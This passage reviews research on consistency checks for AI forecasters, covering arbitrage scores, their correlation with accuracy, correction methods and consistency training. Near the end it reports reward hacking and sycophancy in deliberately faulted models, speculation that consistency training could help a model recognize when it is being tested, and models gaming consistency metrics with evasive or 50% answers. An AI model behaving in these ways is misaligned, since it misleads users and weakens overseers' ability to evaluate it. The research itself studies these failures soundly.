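A consistency violation sets a lower limit on a forecaster's avoidable error, but the actual error may be much larger. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance both to an event happening and to it not happening, and the event's true chance is 90%. The total squared distance from the true probabilities is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34, and the contradiction accounts for only 0.02 of it.

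Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, separate the two parts with a standard formula. Let p and p′ be two answers about the same event, m their midpoint and q the true probability. Then

[(p − q)² + (p′ − q)²] / 2 = (p − p′)² / 4 + (m − q)².

A tester can calculate the disagreement, (p − p′)² / 4, without knowing the outcome. The shared error, (m − q)², stays hidden.

To measure how much error consistency tests miss in practice, Chen and Li created 1,000 problems with exact answers. Each problem gave the sizes of four groups in a population and, in some cases, how likely each group was to produce an observed sensor reading. They tested a hosted decision service called Jev, an open decision model called Kev and two versions of the small model Qwen3.5-4B. Each system gave the probability of the same event twice, once directly and once as a choice between two options. Disagreement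 between the two answers accounted for 11% to 52% of the average absolute error, depending on the system.

Kev and Jev were the two extremes. Kev's answers differed by only 6 percentage points on average but were 29 points from the truth, while Jev's differed by 19 points and were 19 points from the truth. A tester who chose the system with the smaller gap would have chosen the less accurate one. A tester who used a negation check would have chosen correctly, because the probabilities for an event and its negation should sum to 100%, and Kev's sums were off by 51 points on average, compared with 9 for Jev. Four systems are too few to tell how often such reversals happen, but they show that whether consistency predicts accuracy can depend on the check used.

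In extreme cases, consistency checks miss all of a forecaster's error. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes most of Paleka and colleagues' checks. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

Consistency tests may reveal only a small part of a strong forecaster's error. Yuan and colleagues measured a negation error of 0.047 for GPT-5.1, which shows that at least about 0.012 of squared error per forecast was avoidable. The avoidable part is smaller because correcting the two forecasts to the nearest coherent pair moves each by only half the miss. GPT-5.1's Brier score on the original questions was 0.152, part of which is uncertainty that no forecaster could remove. When Yuan and colleagues moved all the forecasts to their nearest coherent values, this score improved by only 2.8%.

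### Correlations across forecasters

A consistency score is most useful if forecasters who make more of the errors it detects also make more of the errors it misses. Paleka and colleagues tested this on their resolved questions by correlating forecasters' average violations with their Brier scores. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

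| Check | Arbitrage score, platform questions | Arbitrage score, news questions | Frequentist metric, platform questions | Frequentist metric, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
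| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

If both measures roughly follow bell curves, the combined correlations of 0.49 to 0.85 mean that the more consistent of two randomly chosen forecasters is also more accurate about 66% to 82% of the time.

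The two checks on conditional probability correlated well with accuracy in every column. Negation, the simplest check, had a clear positive correlation on one set of questions and a negative one on the other. One possible reason is that a weak model can pass the negation check by staying near 50% whenever it is unsure, a strategy that fails Cond, CondCond and But. This cannot be the whole explanation, because answering 50% also passes And, which had fairly high correlations.

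The highest figure, 0.92, probably overstates the link between consistency and accuracy, since it is the largest of 40 correlations for individual checks. The sample was also small, with eight models, some in two versions, and Paleka and colleagues warn that the trends may not hold for future forecasters. With twelve independent forecasters, the 95% interval would be −0.12 to 0.83 for a correlation of 0.49, and 0.54 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.85. The real uncertainty is larger because two versions of one model are not independent.

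Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, such as the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B, because including them would have unfairly strengthened their case. This was cautious, but nobody can make the same exclusion before the questions resolve. A tester may therefore include a forecaster that is consistent but worse than chance, and the published correlations do not measure how often that happens.

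### General ability as a common cause

Better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the models' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The correlations were 0.38 on the news questions and 0.55 on the platform questions.

If consistency and accuracy were connected only through ability as measured by MMLU, the correlation between them could not exceed these figures. The correlations for the combined checks were higher, at 0.49 and 0.66 on the news questions and 0.62 and 0.85 on the platform questions. Consistency may therefore reveal something about forecasting that an MMLU score does not. But with so few forecasters, differences of this size could be due to chance, and MMLU is only a rough measure of ability.

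If general ability drives both consistency and accuracy, a consistency score can still be used to rank models, because better forecasters will tend to score better. The score is less reliable when two models are about equally able, or when a developer trains a model to be more consistent, since that training can change the score without changing the model's ability.

The rank correlation of 0.91 in Andrews and Sarkar's study of stock returns is stronger evidence, because it covers 15 models, including recent ones. It implies that in almost 90% of pairs of models, the more coherent model was also more accurate. However, the models differed much more in coherence than in accuracy. The largest Dutch-book profit was almost 100 times the smallest, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

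Part of this correlation follows from the inequality for squared errors. Mistral Small 3.2 has a mean profit of 0.199, so moving its forecasts to the nearest coherent ones would lower its mean Brier score by at least 0.199² / 14, or about 0.003. That is about a sixth of the gap between the best and worst models. For the most coherent models, the same calculation gives a minimum improvement close to zero.

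Miscounting past returns may explain more of the correlation. The share of past returns in a range is a sensible forecast of the chance that the next day's return will fall in that range, so miscounting makes forecasts less accurate as well as incoherent. The correlation may be weaker on questions about elections or wars, where accuracy depends more on finding and judging evidence.

Andrews and Sarkar also warn that several of the models may have been trained on the outcomes. A model that had memorized every return would be perfectly accurate and coherent, which would strengthen the correlation. Memorization probably had little effect, because the prompts did not name the companies, a model that had memorized many of the returns would have scored far better than 0.197, and OpenAI released the most coherent model before the test period began.

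No published study appears to have repeated Paleka and colleagues' comparison on the leading forecasters of late 2026. The correlations between consistency and accuracy would probably be lower, because the best systems are now close in accuracy. If accuracy varied half as much among the forecasters and the scatter around the trend stayed the same, a correlation of 0.85 would fall to 0.63 and one of 0.49 to 0.27.

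### Whether inconsistent answers are the wrong ones

A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models does not show that a model's inconsistent answers are its least accurate ones. A more accurate model could be more consistent on every question even if each model's inconsistent answers were as accurate as its other answers.

Potash could test directly whether consistency predicts accuracy because his problems had exact answers. In 130 cases per model, he compared the model's direct answer with the indirect answer implied by its conditional probabilities. Larger gaps between the two were associated with larger errors in the direct answer for all seven models, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The table covers the five models that had more than a few large gaps. Gaps and errors are in log-odds. Near 50%, an error of 0.2 is about 5 percentage points, and an error of 1.68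 turns 50% into 84%.

| Model | Mean error when the gap was at most 0.1 | Mean error when the gap was above 0.5 | Indirect answer closer to the truth when the gap was above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.29 | 0.75 | 38% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 50% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.41 | 1.68 | 64% |

A large gap between a model's direct and indirect answers was a good sign of an error, but it did not show which answer was wrong. Gemini's indirect answers were usually more accurate than its direct ones, while Claude Haiku's were usually less accurate.

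Potash notes that part of this link is arithmetic, since two answers can't be far apart unless at least one is far from the truth. Problem difficulty explains another part. The direct answers had a mean error of 0.09 when the records stated every probability and 0.69 when the records used words like "usually". The gaps between answers were mostly larger on the verbal problems too, so a tester could have picked out many of the bad answers from the wording alone. Some of the errors on those problems come from how a model turns "usually" into a number, which is partly a matter of interpretation.

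A consistency check is worth the extra questions only if it improves on information the tester already has, such as the model's stated confidence. Chen and Li kept the half of the problems on which a system's two answers agreed best and calculated the expected loss from decisions based on those answers. This did better than keeping a random half for Jev and one version of Qwen, but better than keeping the most confident half only for Jev. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's trivia test, incoherent confidence was more common on questions the model answered incorrectly.

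The pattern does not carry over to comparisons between topics, so a tester should not assume that a model forecasts worst on the topics where it contradicts itself most. In Yuan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 contradicted itself far more on market questions than on dataset questions, but its Brier score was better on the market questions (0.145 against 0.158). Brier scores for different sets of questions are hard to compare, so the contradictions may still have hurt its market forecasts.

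### Drift and accuracy

*Martingale Score* compares setups, each a combination of model, prompt and reasoning format run on more than 100 questions. It regresses the setups' Brier scores on the absolute value of their martingale scores, with different regressions controlling for question type, reasoning format, model and prompt. Setups with larger absolute martingale scores had worse Brier scores. Controlling for the model is an advantage over the other studies, because differences in general ability between models cannot then produce the result.

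However, the forecasts were poor. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. For chain-of-thought reasoning on forecasting questions, the fitted Brier score was slightly better than that at a martingale score of zero and worse at a martingale score of 0.04. The link between consistency and accuracy therefore comes from models that did about as well as this baseline, and it may not hold for skilled forecasters.

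Using the absolute value also weakens the connection with entrenchment. The largest absolute score on forecasting questions came from DeepSeek V3 debating without a system prompt. Its actual score was −0.093, which means its beliefs tended to move against the prior, and the result was not significantly different from zero. The regression still treats this setup as the worst violator. Random error has a similar effect, because a setup with no drift still gets a positive absolute score unless its estimate is exactly zero.

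The setups are not independent, because they share models and prompts. Two setups with the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, so the 36 setups on forecasting questions provide less information than 36 independent experiments would.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not show a correlation between drift and accuracy for decisions on conference papers. They suggest that the conference's decisions are too noisy to serve as ground truth. Noise would make a real link harder to detect, but the result is equally compatible with no link. The judge model's own assessments of the papers may also have distorted the scores, as the negative values under the one-sided prompt suggest.

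### What the design says about causes

The researchers write that entrenchment harms accuracy and that they demonstrated this causal effect in forecasting. A regression across setups cannot establish causation, because another difference between the setups could affect both drift and accuracy.

The prompts provide better evidence because the researchers assigned them. Reasoning overall brought beliefs slightly closer to the truth, but reasoning under the prior-conforming prompt did not. This suggests that the prompt made reasoning less useful. However, the prompt also prohibited any mention of the opposite view, so the model could not raise considerations that might have improved its forecast. That restriction could have reduced accuracy even if drift itself did no harm.

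A better test would change only the drift, by estimating the slope on half of the questions and subtracting the predictable part of each update on the other half. If the slope is 0.10 and the fitted line crosses zero at 50%, the predictable part of an update from 70% is two points, so a final forecast of 75% would become 73%. This correction should improve the Brier score if entrenchment causes the loss of accuracy, and worsen it if the reasoning was correcting first answers that were too close to 50%.

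### Consistency and the quality of reasoning

The researchers also recommend the martingale score as a measure of reasoning itself, for which accuracy is an incomplete guide. A model may answer correctly from memory, and that success may not carry over to new problems. That is a good reason for a separate measure, but a model can get a low martingale score without reasoning well. A model that ignores its own reasoning and repeats its first answer scores exactly zero, and one whose updates are random and unrelated to the prior scores about zero. The score detects one particular fault, predictable updating, in which the first answer leaves out something the reasoning consistently adds or the final answer consistently exaggerates.

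Consistency between questions is no better as a general measure of reasoning. Matta and colleagues found that chain-of-thought reasoning made models' confidence estimates more useful without making them coherent. In Potash's study, GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest gaps and used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and came third. Comparisons between models are hard to interpret, so Potash also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. Answers to the wording that produced more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent. A general measure of reasoning quality should probably show some effect from additional reasoning, even though more reasoning isn't always better.

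A single violation can be more informative than an average score. One of Potash's problems gave results for 300 batteries from two production lines, some charged slowly and some fast. The question was how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly, whichever line it came from. The correct answer is 60.5%, but DeepSeek V4-Pro gave 67.35%, the share of slowly charged batteries that had kept their capacity. That share is too high because technicians had used slow charging mostly on the older line, whose slowly charged batteries did better. DeepSeek's other answers contained every number needed for the correct calculation, so the contradiction shows that on this question it mistook an observed association for the effect of an intervention.

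### Ranking, rejecting and certifying forecasters

The evidence supports using consistency scores to roughly rank models that differ widely in ability, if nobody has trained the models to pass the checks. The ranking should combine several checks, include conditional questions and use answers from separate sessions. It will not reliably order models that are close in accuracy, as the best forecasters now usually are.

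An inconsistency can be enough to reject a forecaster even if consistency does not correlate with accuracy. Suppose a company needs every probability to be within 10 percentage points of the truth. If a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 15% to its negation, its answers imply both 60% and 85% for the event. At least one of these is wrong by 12.5 points or more, so the company can reject the forecaster without waiting to see whether the event happens.

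Passing the same test would not be enough reason to accept a forecast, because two answers that imply 60% and 61% could both be 30 points too high. Paleka and colleagues hope that the correlation between consistency and accuracy will extend to stronger forecasters and more distant events, which would make consistency useful for questions about 2028 or 2040. But the questions they used to measure the correlation all resolved within about four months. A forecaster may be equally consistent about the next few months and the next decade while being accurate only about the next few months.

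## Making forecasters more consistent

Better models may simply tend to be more consistent, so making a model more consistent might not make its forecasts more accurate. Researchers can test this by making a forecaster more consistent, either by correcting its answers or by training it, and then checking whether its accuracy improves.

### Correcting answers by arbitrage

The calculation behind the arbitrage score also provides a correction, because the trader's best prices are a coherent set of forecasts. Paleka and colleagues used these prices to build ArbitrageForecaster, which answers a question in four steps:

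1. It writes one or more related questions, such as the negation.
2. It asks an ordinary model for a separate forecast on each question.
3. It calculates the trader's prices for the whole group.
4. It returns the price for the original question and discards the others.

ArbitrageForecaster's forecasts can still be inconsistent. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording, and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two forecasts to answer the original question with about 55%. It combines the second and third to answer the reworded question with about 65%.

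Applying the procedure to its own output improves consistency. At depth two, ArbitrageForecaster combines the 55% and the 65% and gives about 60% for the original question. Paleka and colleagues prove that if every forecast settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1 as the depth increases, the violations shrink to zero. They expected the method to work best for negation, because negating a question twice gives roughly the original question, so both answers use the same two forecasts.

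Correcting one question on all ten checks takes 49 model calls, and each extra level of depth multiplies that number by 49. With GPT-4o-mini, this costs about 2 cents per question at depth one and about $2,500 at depth four. Paleka and colleagues therefore used only three checks. They corrected for negation and paraphrase, separately and together, to depth four. They also corrected for expected evidence up to four times in a row, with new related questions each time.

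The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on the news questions at the greatest depth or number of rounds. All rows except the last give average arbitrage scores, and lower is better in every row.

| Measure | No correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
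| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Cond | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each correction improved results on the check it was based on. Correcting for negation reduced negation violations by almost 90%, but And violations rose nearly sixfold, Cond violations doubled, and the Brier score got worse. Paleka and colleagues conclude that their method does not reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks.

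The expected-evidence correction seems to be an exception. It reduced the average violation on all ten checks and improved the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.173, with all of the accuracy gain coming in the first round. Paleka and colleagues had predicted this because they thought the correction would bring relevant considerations into the forecast, but they don't consider the evidence clear. The improvement could also come from averaging. Four rounds combine 13 forecasts into one answer, which reduces random error whether or not the forecasts are logically related. A fair test would compare the corrected forecast with the average of 13 separate answers to the original question. The paraphrase correction also improved the Brier score, and it only averages forecasts across rewordings of the question.

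### Why a correction can make a forecast worse

Correcting for negation made the Brier score worse, even though moving a set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set always lowers its total squared error. Suppose a model gives 90% to P and 50% to not-P. These answers imply odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1 for P. The trader's price corresponds to their geometric mean, 3 to 1, so the forecast for P falls to 75% and the forecast for not-P falls to 25%.

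| Measure | P true: before | P true: after | P false: before | P false: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score, both forecasts | −0.80 | −0.58 | −3.00 | −2.77 |
| Logarithmic score, P only | −0.11 | −0.29 | −2.30 | −1.39 |
| Squared error, both forecasts | 0.260 | 0.125 | 1.060 | 1.125 |
| Squared error, P only | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.810 | 0.563 |

The pair's logarithmic score (higher is better) improves by 0.22 in both cases, as the arbitrage calculation guarantees. But ArbitrageForecaster returns only the forecast for P, which gets worse if P is true. That forecast's expected squared error falls only if the true chance of P is below 82.5%, halfway between the old forecast and the new one.

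The guarantee also applies to the logarithmic score, whereas Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score. If P is false, the pair's squared error rises from 1.060 to 1.125. Moving to 70% and 30%, the nearest coherent pair, would lower the pair's squared error whether P is true or false, but would still worsen the forecast for P if P is true.

A correction therefore helps only if the forecast for the related question adds useful information. Models may be bad at answering negated questions, especially complicated ones. Suppose a model gives coherent forecasts of 30% for P and 20% for "P and Q", but misjudges the negation of "P and Q" and gives it 50%. The negation correction raises "P and Q" to 33%. If P stays at 30%, the forecasts now fail the And check. This possible explanation would account for both the new violations and the loss of accuracy.

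Dragonevskiy also found mixed effects when moving a small model's answers about facts to the nearest coherent values. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that worded the same claim in two ways. The correction that Yuan and colleagues applied to GPT-5.1's forecasts improved accuracy, but only slightly.

A forecaster can also ask related questions together. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang et al., 2025) describes a winner of Metaculus's bot tournament that did this. If asked whether the first negative economic growth would come in the fall, the bot also asked about summer and winter. Its victory is encouraging but does not show how much this method contributed, because the bots differed in many other ways.

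### Training on outcomes

Chandak and colleagues tested the reverse by training Qwen3-8B to be accurate and measuring whether it became more consistent. They generated about 52,000 open-ended questions from news articles, most of them with a person or place as the answer. The model had to answer each question and give the probability that its answer was right. It earned one point for a correct answer plus a score for the stated probability. They also trained it on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and they did not reward consistency.

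On Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028, the average arbitrage score fell from 0.031 to 0.026, a reduction of 15%. The frequentist metric fell by 4%. (The main text of the paper gives reductions of 44% and 19%, but its results for the ten individual checks support the smaller figures.)

| Check | Arbitrage score before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
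| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Cond | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| CondCond | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |

Accuracy training thus made the model somewhat more consistent overall but worse on the simplest check. One possible reason is that open-ended questions are hard. In one of Chandak and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B answered only 22% of them correctly even after training, so a model rewarded for honest confidence will learn to give low probabilities. If it also does this on yes-or-no questions, it may give 30% to both an event and its negation. Low probabilities violate the negation rule but easily satisfy rules such as And. This is a guess, because the published averages do not show whether the two forecasts summed to less than 1.

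Lee and colleagues propose adding other rewards to the one for correct outcomes, including a reward for consistent reasoning. They worry that a model can earn rewards on yes-or-no questions without learning to reason properly, because bad reasoning often leads to the right answer by luck. Chandak and colleagues used open-ended questions partly because they share this concern.

### Training against a bettor

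Dragonevskiy trained models directly on a betting penalty, using factual claims instead of forecasts. In the first experiment, four control runs trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the correct answers to factual questions. Four other runs added a penalty equal to the profit of the best possible bettor who could bet only on a claim and its negation, or only on one claim posed in two question formats.

On new negation pairs, the median profit was 0.331 against the control runs and 0.003 against the penalized ones. But two of the four penalized runs had collapsed, and their accuracy on questions about chains of comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, and a bettor who relies only on logic can't profit from either. The model either gave about 50% to everything or gave extreme answers that were consistent with each other but no longer related to the truth.

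The next experiment added a calibration term, 0.5 × (p − t)², where p is the model's probability and t is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The term did not apply to claims about invented objects, for which the model should answer 50%. Eight of the ten main runs were stable, with a median negation profit averaging 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for the controls. The calibration term may not be the only cause, because Dragonevskiy also weakened the betting penalty in these runs and kept the version of each model that did best on a validation test. Four runs with the original penalty strength also did well on average, so the weaker penalty was not essential.

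Further runs with the calibration term but no bettor separated the two effects.

| Training | Negation profit | Profit across two formats |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| With calibration term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| With calibration term and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The calibration term helped with negation, but only the bettor made the answers agree across formats. The main runs, which used both terms, removed nearly all the negation violations but hardly changed accuracy on new facts, which was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for the controls.

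The settings did not transfer reliably to Qwen2.5-7B, where one of four runs collapsed. Four later runs used either a weaker betting penalty or a stronger calibration term, and none collapsed, but four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved.

Dragonevskiy also concludes that, even before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model appeared coherent partly because it was extremely confident. SmolLM3-3B, from another developer, was much more confident about real claims than invented ones, so the problem may be specific to certain model families.

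### The case for training on consistency

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train models on the relations between their answers. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults that only a comparison would reveal. For example, a model's answer may look reasonable by itself but change whenever the user expresses a different opinion. They also argue that judging whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing consistent answers, and often requires no ground truth.

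Their general method defines a function φ that is higher when a group of answers is more consistent. The developer then trains the model to maximize

ordinary training objective + λ × expected value of φ,

where λ sets how much consistency counts. The developer can also treat consistency as a strict constraint, or pull the model towards the closest set of answers that satisfies it.

Andrews proposes using the Dutch-book profit as a penalty in this kind of training, because it covers every rule of probability at once. A developer can also generate unlimited training questions without waiting for outcomes.

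If the bettor's best stakes are unique and the stake on event i is bᵢ, the derivative of the profit with respect to the forecast pᵢ is −bᵢ. Training would therefore raise the price of tickets the bettor buys and lower the price of those the bettor sells. In the earlier stock example, the forecasts for A and B were too low relative to the forecast for C. The penalty would push A and B up and C down equally strongly, even if only C was wrong. It would not correct smaller contradictions elsewhere until the bettor's best strategy involved them.

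The same ambiguity affects behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026), by some of the same researchers as *Position*, trains a model's descriptions of its own behaviour to match what it does. If a model complies with a request that its stated rule forbids, the training can either make the model refuse or relax the rule. Both outcomes are consistent, but a developer may find only one acceptable.

Consistency training can strengthen a model's existing faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied it to models with deliberately introduced faults. The training suppressed reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but amplified sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Africa and Mani recommend repeating safety tests after consistency training. A sycophantic forecaster could move all its forecasts towards the user's view,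 and the forecasts could remain coherent if they moved together.

Pres and colleagues discuss a more speculative risk. Strong pressure to be consistent across many situations could lead a model to develop a stable representation of itself, which might help it recognize when it is being tested. They do not think this objection is decisive, because a model that describes itself reliably should also be easier to oversee.

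### When the measure becomes the target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Paleka and colleagues warn that training could improve consistency scores without improving forecasts. Pres and colleagues describe a similar danger, that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming so cautious that it says little. They recommend combining consistency training with ordinary objectives, or limiting how far the training can move the model from its original behaviour.

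A model rewarded for outcomes can still give evasive answers. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only the quality of the stated probability, their model answered "Unknown", with a confidence near zero, about 40% of the time. Adding a point for a correct answer reduced this to about 4%.

One safeguard is to test a model on checks that it did not train on. Such checks showed that the negation correction had made GPT-4o-mini less consistent overall. Dragonevskiy tested whether training Phi-3.5, a small model from another family, would carry over to a new wording. Training used "it is not the case that" for negation, and the test used "it is false that" (both in Russian). The profit rose from almost zero to 0.005, still far below the 0.126 for the control runs. However, new wordings and rules can't detect every collapse, because a model that answers 50% to everything passes most checks, even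 those it did not train on.

Varying the checks during training is another safeguard. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing them at random, or using a second model to find questions that the forecaster will answer inconsistently, an approach Andrews also recommends. Dragonevskiy tried a simple version with a small network that divided its stake among eight bets. Four were genuine, and four were decoys that paired a claim with the negation of an unrelated one. The network learned to put 75% of its stake on the genuine bets, up from about 50%. The language model trained against it became about as coherent as those trained against the exact bettor, but its accuracy on chains of comparisons averaged only 73.5%, compared with 91.4% for the main runs. Searching harder for contradictions doesn't solve the problem of uninformative answers, since such answers may be consistent with each other.

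Training on the martingale score would raise a similar problem, because a model could reach zero by ignoring its own reasoning. The developer would also have to decide whether to change the answer given before reasoning or the one given after. Kim and colleagues' self-consistency loss changes only the earlier prediction. That approach would suit the martingale score only if the answer after reasoning is the better one, and checking that requires knowing the outcomes.

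Outcomes can also keep a model's answers informative, as the calibration term did for factual claims, but they help only indirectly with distant events. Suppose a model has learned from past drug approvals to give a new drug a 40% chance of approval by 2027. To be consistent, its forecast for approval by 2035 must be at least 40%, but 45% and 95% would both meet that requirement.
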